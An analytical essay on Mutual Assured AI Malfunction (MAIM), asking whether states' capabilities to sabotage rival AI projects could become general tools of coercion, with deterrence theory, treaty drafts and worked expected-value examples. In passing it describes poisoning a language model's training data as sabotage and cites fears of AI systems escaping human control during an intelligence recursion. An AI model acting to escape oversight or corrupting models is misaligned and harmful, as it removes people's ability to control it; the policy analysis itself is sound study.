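# Capabilities to Disable Rival AI Projects as a General Instrument of Coercion

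## What disabling an AI project involves, and when it becomes coercion

Several proposals for avoiding a race to superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) depend on states being able to sabotage each other's attempts to build it. The best known is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former CEO of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. These "maiming attacks" range from covertly tampering with software to firing a missile at a data centre. A state that prepares them gains the ability to damage expensive and important things in another country. It might use that ability against targets other than AI projects, or to obtain concessions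 unrelated to AI.

### Why a state would want to stop a rival

The usual reason for disabling a rival's AI project is fear of domination. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly build weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They emphasize pace more than any single weapon, because such a country would keep fielding new breakthroughs faster than anyone could answer them. Promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure rivals, as in their example of Russia hearing such promises from the United States. The most likely route to such a lead is what they call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous research in which AI systems build their successors. A country only months ahead could use one to leave the others far behind.

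The other reason is fear of losing control. During a recursion, AI systems would design their successors with very little human oversight, and perhaps no state could control the resulting systems. Allies and rivals alike have reason to worry about this, because a system that escaped its makers' control would endanger both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that argues for cooperation over competition, gives the same two motives.

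Jacob Stokes, a former US national security official, questions the first fear in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He writes that even artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks) would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power and might fail. This is a stronger reason to think an attack unwise than to think it unlikely, since governments act on what they fear. Stokes himself counts loss of control among the ways AGI could shift the balance of power, and he advises the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

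### The escalation ladder

MAIM's proponents rank the possible attacks by severity in an escalation ladder. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies two uses for such a ladder. It gives a rival the chance to back down after a small attack, before a larger one. It also lets the attacker, who cannot know beforehand how well gentler methods will work, find out whether harsher ones are necessary.

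Espionage does no damage in itself. It gives the spying state access to a rival's research plans, training results and sometimes its models, and shows how far the rival has progressed. Whoever orders the spying needs people or network access inside the rival's laboratories, and analysts who can tell an ordinary training run from the start of a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most labs as remarkably lax. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard some weakness in security as necessary for an arrangement in which rival states can see and sabotage each other's progress, though security must still keep AI models from non-state groups.

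Covert sabotage can target the training process, the data or the supply of chips. If it works, the victim may blame bad luck or bad engineering. The attacker needs undetected access and detailed knowledge of how the rival trains its models. Poisoning the data may take little effort. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant however large the training set grew. MIRI doubts that tampering achieves much, because developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier copy, so the attacker gains only a delay. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both sides' AI programmes continued at a reduced pace,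 though MIRI concedes that the sample is small.

An overt cyberattack gives up concealment and can target the hardware. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, though according to MIRI it probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips would be harder to disable in a single attack because they are in many places, differ in make and belong to several operators, any of whom can cut the power on noticing something wrong. According to *Tipping the Scales* (CNAS, 2025), a sophisticated attack also takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which partly explains why cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

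The next method is to strike data centres or the power plants that supply them. This requires missiles or drones within range, a list of targets, and readiness to absorb retaliation. The targets are easy to find. Project Rainier, the Amazon site in Indiana that serves the AI company Anthropic, directly draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that buildings so large and hot are hard to put underground. Drones have already damaged data centres. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, with outages across the region.

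Power plants are a less certain target. Delaney includes energy infrastructure in his restatement of the MAIM argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, but on-site backup power can keep a data centre running without the grid. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) report two recent events in which this happened in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*. They were studying whether American authorities could shut down a runaway system at home, but a foreign attacker would face the same obstacle. Cutting the power would also black out any homes and hospitals on the same supply.

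Broader hostilities, at the top of the ladder, extend to assets unrelated to AI and require ordinary armed forces and the will to use them. Stokes, quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, thinks that cyberattacks on a rival's AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. The options in the middle of the ladder may stop working, however. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert interference, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone.

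MIRI notes that some people think a recursion could plausibly be too fast for rivals to detect and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja, writing five months later, say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. A serious cyberattack also takes months to plan, so a state that waited for proof of a recursion could easily start too late. It would have to gain access to the rival's systems beforehand and keep it for as long as the danger lasted. Hendrycks and Khoja say that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of a cyber command's mandate "even in low-stakes situations". The state would therefore have this capability even when no rival was near superintelligence, and could use it then for other purposes.

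### Deterrence, compellence, denial and punishment

Coercion means using threatened or limited harm to change what another party chooses to do. The victim must be able to avoid the harm, or further harm, by behaving differently. A state that destroys a data centre simply to be rid of it has used force but not coerced anyone, because the victim had nothing to decide.

Coercive threats differ in purpose. *Deterrence* is meant to keep someone from doing something, while *compellence* is meant to make them do something or stop what they are already doing. Threats also differ in how they work. *Denial* discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while *punishment* discourages it by threatening harm beyond the act's failure.

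A parent who wants a teenager to stay off an online game after midnight can threaten beforehand to cut the internet connection as soon as the game starts (deterrence by denial) or to stop the month's pocket money (deterrence by punishment). If the teenager is already playing at one in the morning, the parent can keep dropping the connection until the game is not worth continuing (compellence by denial) or take away a week's pocket money for every further 15 minutes of play (compellence by punishment).

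MAIM starts as deterrence by denial, since a state has little reason to spend billions on a project that rivals will ruin. At the top of the escalation ladder, where the attacks spread to non-AI assets, it becomes deterrence by punishment. MIRI expects states to end up there, because sabotage that only delays a project will not deter a government that sees its survival at stake. That would be worse, since strategists often consider credible denial more stable and less escalatory than punishment. MAIM also involves compellence. A state that attacks a recursion already under way wants its rival to stop, and MAIM's proponents also hope that the threat of maiming will make rivals accept inspections.

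Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues have called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. Both can be right under the definition above. The threat is coercive because it is meant to influence a rival's choices, but it may still be justified.

### Changing the target or the demand

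The household example also shows two ways the use of a coercive tool can change. The holder can attach a new demand to the same threat ("Mow the lawn, or I cut the connection") or keep the demand and threaten a different target ("Stay off the game, or I take your bicycle"). A state that can disable AI projects could do either or both. The table gives a hypothetical case for each combination, with A as the holder and B as the state under threat.

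| | The demand concerns B's AI project | The demand concerns something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The target is an AI data centre** | A threatens to disable the data centre unless B halts an intelligence recursion running there. | A threatens the same data centre unless B lowers its tariffs on A's steel. |
| **The target is something else** | A threatens B's power grid unless B admits inspectors to its AI laboratories. | A threatens B's power grid unless B gives up its claim to a disputed island. |

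The top left-hand case is the only one that is MAIM in its narrow form, and the only one in which the threat clearly works by denial. Disabling a data centre can make a superintelligence project fail, but it can't make a tariff fail. If A demands the removal of a tariff instead, its threat becomes one of punishment, even though the weapon and the building are the same.

Making a new demand also means A cannot stay anonymous. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that MAIM can work even when nobody can trace the sabotage, because the risk of sabotage alone discourages the project. But a state that wants lower tariffs has to let its victim know who is demanding them.

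MAIM's proponents say that a state can get a rival to accept inspections by threatening to maim its AI projects. MIRI objects that a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot see until inspections begin. The state could instead threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival admitted inspectors. MIRI calls this blackmail, and apparently unprecedented, but thinks that would-be deterrers might have no better option short of war. A state could therefore threaten new targets without any new aim, because its original threat had not worked.

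The island case does not have to involve an AI project. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) reports, citing earlier scholarship, that many states already use cyber weapons to attack or threaten critical infrastructure because disruption and the prospect of mass civilian deaths give them leverage.

A recent threat against data centres was tied to a demand unrelated to AI. In November 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened US-linked data centres in the Middle East if the White House ordered new strikes on Iran. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him telling CNN that "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet." Rezaei wanted to deter military action, not to make the United States give up an AI project. The episode is good evidence that a state can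 threaten data centres to gain leverage in a dispute about something else. But it is weak evidence about what a state would do with tools built specially against AI projects, because Iran was relying on missiles and drones it already had.

### What dependence on AI and AI labour add

A threat against a data centre can extract only so much, and the limit depends on what the victim stands to lose. Let *L* be the victim's loss if the attack comes, *p* the chance of an attack if the victim refuses, and *q* the chance of one even if it complies. A victim that simply weighs expected costs will give up something worth *c* when

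*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

Suppose *p* is 20% and *q* is 5%. If the data centre does nothing but research and its loss would cost 10 billion dollars, the victim should concede at most 1.5 billion dollars' worth. If banks, hospitals and freight companies also run on the same machines, so that the loss would cost 200 billion, the ceiling rises to 30 billion, although the attacker's weapon has not changed. A weapon that can hit only AI data centres therefore gains coercive value as the economy comes to depend on them, and its holder might be able to demand more each year even while keeping it strictly to its intended target.

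Rezaei was betting on this kind of dependence. Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, notes that Iran's economic leverage had for decades come largely from its position on the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for Gulf oil, and that American investment in Gulf data centres has given it something else to threaten. He doubts Rezaei's forecast of a crisis worse than 1929, for which Rezaei offered no evidence. The United States should have about half of the world data centre market by 2030, Gulf states have shown that they can intercept attacks, and an industry spread over many countries can absorb local losses. In the formula, *L* for the Gulf sites is much smaller than the value of American AI as a whole. It would grow if work that users could not quickly move became concentrated in a few places.

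AI could also make attacks easier to prepare. Much of an attacker's labour goes into finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software or hardware) and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* identifies cyber conflict as the field where AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a significant margin. If AI systems did this work with little human labour, the thousands of hours that CNAS counts would limit a state less. The state could prepare attacks on more targets at once and replace its exploits as defenders repaired the flaws.

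It would also need to secure the cooperation of fewer people before an attack. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* describes the extreme case, a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate without human input if an enemy killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from cyberspace.

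## The case for holding the capacity for defence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) holds that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not they have recognized it. MAIM's proponents therefore do not think they are introducing a new threat.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims. *Descriptive MAIM* is the forecast that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. *Normative MAIM* is the claim that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage, and that people should try to bring this about. The case for a defensive capacity draws on both claims, that sabotage is coming anyway and that states should organize it.

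### Sabotage as the existing situation

The forecast rests on fears of domination and loss of control, and on the difficulty of protecting a large AI project. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach it, and rivals could sabotage it during the years of construction. Any single rival that found the project intolerable could act against it, so a state seeking a monopoly would have to reassure all its rivals. Deterrence of this kind requires states to understand their situation, but it does not require a treaty.

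Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so these examples are better evidence that states consider such attacks than that they carry them out. Hendrycks and Khoja give a closer parallel, the American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which included air strikes in June 2025, although Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

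If cyber commands already routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology, rejecting MAIM would not remove that capacity. Hendrycks and Khoja think rejection would leave "unstructured preemption", in which states attack too early or by mistake because they cannot see what a rival is doing. A country with a weak AI programme, like Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Rehman and his colleagues at RAND warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature maiming attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger and that MAIM would reduce it.

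This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to abolish the capacity by declining to endorse it, but a weaker argument for enlarging the capacity, which MAIM's proponents also recommend. The routine work of a cyber command does not amount to deterrence either, because a rival must expect an attack to be deterred by it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation. They expect attitudes to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself, would have sounded absurd in 1930.

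### How likely the standoff is

Delaney quantifies the forecast for the case in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He divides this case into three steps, each of which assumes the earlier ones.

| Step | Delaney's probability | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects that a US monopoly on superintelligence would almost totally disempower it. | 70% | Automated AI research could turn a small American lead into unrivalled military dominance. | Even a superintelligence might struggle to neutralize every Chinese nuclear weapon. |
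| China attacks, and delays US AI development by at least six months. | 60% | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty afterwards. | China might fear retaliation, or hope to catch up by stealing American models. |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war. | 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China might limit its own AI in return. | American leaders might think China was bluffing, or move the work to hardened sites. |

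By near-total disempowerment Delaney means that the Chinese Communist Party has lost power or that China has ceased to be a great power. Multiplying the three probabilities gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Delaney describes this 25% as the chance that the standoff slows AI development by at least six months. But by his own definitions, the delay occurs at the second step, so its probability is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States then gives way. In the remaining 17%, China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down, which is presumably where the risk of a major war is greatest.

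These are one researcher's judgements. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each step would raise the result to 39%, and subtracting ten would lower it to 15%. The steps also leave out cases in which a Chinese threat succeeds before any attack. Delaney finds the strategic logic of sabotage strong but thinks the full standoff unlikely. On his figures, China is more likely to use the capacity to serious effect than to get what it wants that way.

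Whether to want the standoff is a separate question, and Delaney thinks reasonable people can differ greatly on it. Someone who believes that nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some strikes on data centres to get one, while someone more afraid of a nuclear winter would not.

### Sabotage as self-defence

Hendrycks and Khoja describe threats of sabotage as self-defence because they see the bid for total dominance as the real act of coercion. They argue that the threat helps preserve a balance of power and can be a proportionate response.

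If this argument works, it also limits the holder, which cannot claim to be defending itself against domination when it threatens a data centre over steel tariffs. But the holder decides for itself how dangerous a rival's project is, and it may be wrong. Delaney and Peter Wildeford have questioned whether either superpower could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to widen that gap. If Hendrycks and Khoja are mistaken, a state could sincerely believe it was defending itself and attack a project that never threatened it.

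A clear line between tolerable and intolerable projects would make such mistakes less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at the recursion itself, which they say states would clearly be justified in disrupting. Delaney doubts there would be a clear moment to act, because automation can increase gradually and the United States could expand its computing power and training runs in steps too small to provoke a response.

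Hendrycks and Khoja do not think deterrence needs such precision. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about deterrence, but ambiguity makes it harder to limit the capacity to its original purpose. When only the holder knows where the line is, other countries cannot easily tell whether an attack was defensive.

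Rehman and his colleagues argue that a determined rival has little to gain by halting, because it loses its AI programme whether it halts voluntarily or suffers a maiming attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against such a rival, because it could steer the rival towards less dangerous methods than a recursion and force it to spend money on protection that would otherwise pay for research. They add that if the rival fortified its project and refused to negotiate despite repeated smaller attacks, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerence and could justifiably consider harsher steps. This last argument is the weakest, because a state under repeated attack has good reason to protect its data centres even if it has no plan to dominate anyone.

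### Measures to keep the use narrow

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep maiming attacks from growing into a wider conflict. Some limit the holder's intentions and others limit only the side effects of an attack, but hardly any limit the weapon itself.

**Declaring the escalation ladder** affects a state's intentions but leaves its capabilities unchanged. If each side knows beforehand which steps the other might take, it is less likely to mistake a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. A state that has promised to begin with covert sabotage also risks some embarrassment if it begins with missiles. But the ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* ends with threats to non-AI assets, so a state could follow it faithfully and still threaten targets other than AI projects.

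Developing more cyberattacks against AI projects would give states more weapons. The hope is that a state with good ways of spoiling a training run will not need missiles. A tool that could only spoil training runs would have few other uses, but Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to be able to undermine power and cooling, which many other buildings depend on. They favour cyberattacks partly because some leave few signs and should cause "minimal diplomatic fallout". This makes escalation less likely after any one attack, but it may also tempt the holder to attack more often.

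**Building data centres in remote places** limits only the side effects of an attack. During the Cold War the superpowers kept missile silos far from large cities, and Hendrycks and colleagues want the same for large data centres, so that an attack would not endanger a city's population. Remote locations would not protect people elsewhere who rely on a data centre's services. They might also make a strike easier to order, since fewer people would die.

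The holder may intend to disable only destabilizing AI projects. It would then disable a data centre used for recursive AI self-improvement but spare one that ran consumer chatbots. It can do this only if it knows what each data centre is doing.

Inspections would supply that knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries permitted unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. Inspections would help a well-meaning holder avoid mistakes, but they would not stop a holder that knew a data centre was harmless and wanted to threaten it anyway. A thorough inspection might even reveal which sites the rival's economy depends on most. To reduce this danger, an AI system could examine the code and commands on site and report little more than whether the facility complied, a proposal that Hendrycks and colleagues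 call speculative.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want potential victims to show restraint, through understandings against fortifying data centres. These would resemble the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Such understandings would preserve the deterrent without narrowing its use, because a rival could attack an exposed data centre over a tariff as easily as over a recursion.

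Only the joint off-switches in this programme, which several states would control together, would physically prevent the holder from choosing another target or making another demand. Its proponents otherwise rely on states seeing that restraint is in their interest. They also see the standoff as temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can replace the standoff with mutual verification.

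### Force behind a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development because they think states would break it if nobody threatened force. Some advocates of a moratorium agree that it needs force behind it. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (jacquesthibs, 2023), a forum post, reproduces the main passages. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He later explained that he did not mean the first use of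 nuclear weapons, and that he wanted countries to state their intentions plainly so that nobody would think they were bluffing.

Readers on the forum disagreed about whether this was treaty enforcement. David Mathers objected that Yudkowsky would attack countries that had never signed. Daniel_Eth replied that a country outside the Biological Weapons Convention could also expect retaliation for flagrantly disregarding it, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come before force. JWS cited Israel's air strikes on nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. As JWS conceded, neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so the cases are poor guides to a strike on the United States or China.

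*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests that a treaty might not need to provide for force. Once political leaders understood how dangerous a race was for everyone, the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce the treaty. Even such a treaty would depend on a capacity to attack, because states would have less reason to fear conflict with rivals that could not harm them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, sets out what a treaty backed by force might contain. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the number of calculations used to train a model) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

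Article XII of the draft permits members to take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules, or imminently intends to. The target does not have to be a member. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military attacks on AI hardware and facilities. A country may leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and members may still attack it if it pursues superintelligence afterwards.

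The draft attaches these limits:

- Force is a last resort. Except when time is short, members first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- An action must be necessary and proportionate. Members minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- Members may not use an action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing broader military aims.
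- The acting state publishes a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, as soon as security permits.
- It stops when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the relevant assets, or when the acting state itself decides that the threat has passed.
- An Executive Council reviews every action and can respond to misuse, for example by calling for sanctions.

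These limits on the holder's intentions are much firmer than those in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and they forbid several kinds of misuse by name. But they do not limit the weapons, and a member needs no permission before it attacks. The council initially consists of only the United States and China and acts by consensus, so either could probably block a finding against itself. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the requirements, which removes one of the usual reasons for restraint.

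The grounds for an attack are broad as well. The draft presumes that any unauthorized AI development that breaks its training limits is aimed at superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. A country that repeated that training run in breach of the agreement would count as seeking superintelligence, although an attack on it would still have to be necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and they call their numbers guesses that need further study.

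Similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues made it explicit to strengthen deterrence and include rules against abuse. But most of those rules apply to attacks, and a coercer may need only a threat. For example, the United States could hint that a smaller country's data centres might come under suspicion unless that country lowered a tariff. The hint would not be a Protective Action, so the United States would owe no public statement and face no automatic review. If the smaller country belonged to the coalition, it could complain to the Executive Council, but the United States could withhold its consent to any remedy there.

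## The objection that the threat cannot stay confined to AI projects

Using such an agreement to press a smaller country over a tariff would be an abuse. But MIRI's governance team argued in April 2025 that even a state that only wanted to stop a dangerous AI project might have to threaten other things too. First, a state that cannot see inside its rival's laboratories has to get inspectors in, and threatening the project may not be enough to make the rival admit them. Second, sabotage may only delay a project, and the threat of a delay might not deter a determined rival.

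### Threats to obtain inspections

Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage its rival's project if the rival starts an intelligence recursion. To carry out this threat, the state has to know when a recursion has started, and its spies may not be able to tell. MIRI notes that a model trained to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, so a rival can come close to a recursion without aiming for one. A foreign government has to judge a model's capabilities from a distance, when even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Developers can also make a finished model considerably more capable through further training and better supporting software.

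Inspectors would see more, but the rival has to admit them. MAIM's proponents hope to win this access by threatening a maiming attack, which MIRI calls circular. With A as the state making the threat and B as its rival, the argument runs as follows:

1. A threatens to maim B's AI project if B starts a recursion.
2. A cannot tell whether B has started one until its inspectors have access.
3. B knows this, so the threat gives it little reason to let the inspectors in.
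4. A therefore needs a threat that it can carry out without knowing whether B has started a recursion.

A could threaten to punish B for refusing inspections, since a refusal is easy to see. But A still wouldn't know which of B's data centres are dangerous, if any, so it would have to threaten what MIRI calls "assets that are not clearly associated with dangerous AI development". These could be ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI.

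This explains well why A might threaten harmless AI projects, but less well why A would threaten a power grid. A would need to threaten the grid only if B cared too little about its ordinary data centres to give in to threats against them.

A also has some ways out of the circle. Its spies may see enough to make B nervous, even if they cannot be certain. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI development will remain visible, since developers might spread it over many sites or hide it underground. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that a recursion would involve thousands of AIs, probably take months, and be detectable. If A had even a 50% chance of noticing, B could not treat the original threat as empty.

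B might also accept inspections without being threatened if A opened its own laboratories in return. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to prefer seeing into each other's projects over an all-out race. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Governments that agreed would want to prove their own restraint, so they would have a reason to admit inspectors even without a threat.

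MIRI's own remedy is to draw the line earlier, at something outsiders can monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. A would then know when B had crossed the line and could threaten the chips themselves. The threat would stay confined to AI, but it would cover much more AI activity, because A would be threatening B for building any large cluster, whatever B meant to use it for. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

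The circularity argument therefore holds when A's spies see little, B refuses a mutual exchange, and A insists on a line that only inspectors can check. The first two conditions could easily hold between the United States and China, but the third depends on where A chooses to draw its line.

### When sabotage alone would deter

Sabotage might not deter a rival even if the state threatening it had perfect information. Developers can return to an earlier copy of a model after tampering, and Wildeford and Delaney add that they can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Sabotage might then reduce a project's chance of success without ruining it.

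The following example uses invented figures, only to illustrate the argument. State B values success at 1,000, where success means reaching superintelligence before its rivals. The project costs 50 and has a 50% chance of success if nobody interferes. B's expected net gain is

0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450.

Sabotage by A would cut the chance of success to 30%, which leaves B with

0.3 × 1,000 − 50 = 250.

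A has destroyed almost half of B's expected gain, but B still does better by building than by abstaining, which it values at zero. To deter B, A must threaten a further expected loss of more than 250. That loss has to fall on something B values other than the project, because the calculation already counts the project's whole 50 as spent.

The threatened harm may have to be much larger than 250. If B believes A is only 50% likely to carry out the threat, the harm must exceed 500. B might also escape punishment if its project succeeded, since Mazarr thinks a state that reached superintelligence before it was hit could prevent the attack. B would then suffer only in the 70% of cases in which its project failed, and even if A were certain to punish it then, the harm would have to exceed 250 ÷ 0.7, or about 357.

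Sabotage is enough by itself when B expects to lose money on the sabotaged project. If *V* is the value of success, *C* the cost, and *p* the chance of success after sabotage, this happens when

*p* × *V* < *C*.

In the example, A would have to push B's chance of success below 5%. The table shows how the answer changes with the figures.

| Case | Value of success | Cost | Chance after sabotage | B's expected net gain | Is sabotage enough? |
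|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1,000 | 50 | 30% | 250 | No |
| Sabotage works much better | 1,000 | 50 | 4% | −10 | Yes |
| The project costs much more | 1,000 | 320 | 30% | −20 | Yes |
| B gains much less from success | 150 | 50 | 30% | −5 | Yes |
| B thinks its survival is at stake | 10,000 | 50 | 30% | 2,950 | No |

Sabotage could work much better than MIRI expects if B's lead is short. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States, so an attack that delayed the American project by a year could end the American lead. When a state wants superintelligence mainly in order to be first, a long enough delay is as bad as failure. But the United States could keep its lead by sabotaging China's project in return, as players often did in the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes.

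Hendrycks and Khoja claim, as one benefit of MAIM, that it raises a rival's costs, because the threat of sabotage forces the rival to spend money on protection. In the example, the added expense alone would deter B only if it raised the project's cost from 50 to more than 300. Protection would presumably also make sabotage less effective, so the cost would have to rise even further to deter B.

**B might gain less from success** if A could steal the finished model. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney argued that theft is a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. B might also fear losing control of what it built. Suppose B thought a successful project had a 45% chance of ending in a loss of control, which would be as bad as a controlled superintelligence would be good. The value of success would fall from 1,000 to 100, and B would expect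 to gain nothing even without interference. A might then achieve more by persuading B of the danger than by threatening it.

The last row is the most awkward for MAIM because the belief that gives A a reason to threaten B also makes B harder to deter. MAIM's proponents justify sabotage by arguing that a rival's superintelligence could threaten a state's survival. If B takes the same view of A's project, B will value its own success very highly, and A would have to reduce B's chance of success below 0.5% to deter it by sabotage alone.

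*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the RAND commentary that called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", noted that halting a programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack. In the example, an attack leaves B worse off than halting only by the 50 it spends on the project. Even if A's attack were certain to ruin the project, B would go ahead unless it thought the attack at least 90% likely to come. B may well doubt that an attack is that likely. Wildeford and Delaney argue that A might be deterred from attacking, and cite a 2018 American policy document that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

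Governments do not simply maximize expected gains, and MIRI accepts that a cautious government might give up the project because it would probably fail. In the original example, B has a 70% chance of losing 50 and a 30% chance of gaining 950. B would abstain only if it weighted each unit lost about eight times as heavily as each unit gained. Fear of a wider war might make it this cautious, but fear of being dominated could make it reckless.

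The example shows that A may need more leverage than sabotage provides, but A would not necessarily have to attack other targets to get it. A could threaten economic sanctions, and MIRI suggests that states could combine threats with rewards. If A offered B a share worth 100 in the benefits of A's own AI, the further loss A needed to threaten would fall from 250 to 150. Destroying B's data centre might even be enough by itself if banks and hospitals also depended on it, because the losses would then extend well beyond the project.

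Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a rival it fails to stop. This is a good reply if A is content with delay, because A can then sabotage the project and threaten nothing else. But they also claim that MAIM will deter destabilizing projects, and they want states to demonstrate that they are willing to escalate. A state that insists on stopping a determined rival, rather than just delaying it, is likely to need broader threats.

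### What MAIM's proponents concede

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put threats to non-AI assets at the top of their escalation ladder, so they do not claim that every threat would stay confined to AI projects. They also warn that a rival's superintelligence might bring a cyberweapon able to destroy a state's critical infrastructure. A state at the top of the ladder could therefore threaten the kind of harm it had set out to prevent.

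This is not a contradiction, since nuclear powers also threaten to use nuclear weapons to prevent nuclear attacks, and a cyberweapon designed by a superintelligence might be far more destructive than anything states have now. But a state has a reason to take the most extreme step whenever milder ones fail, which they often will if sabotage usually only causes delay.

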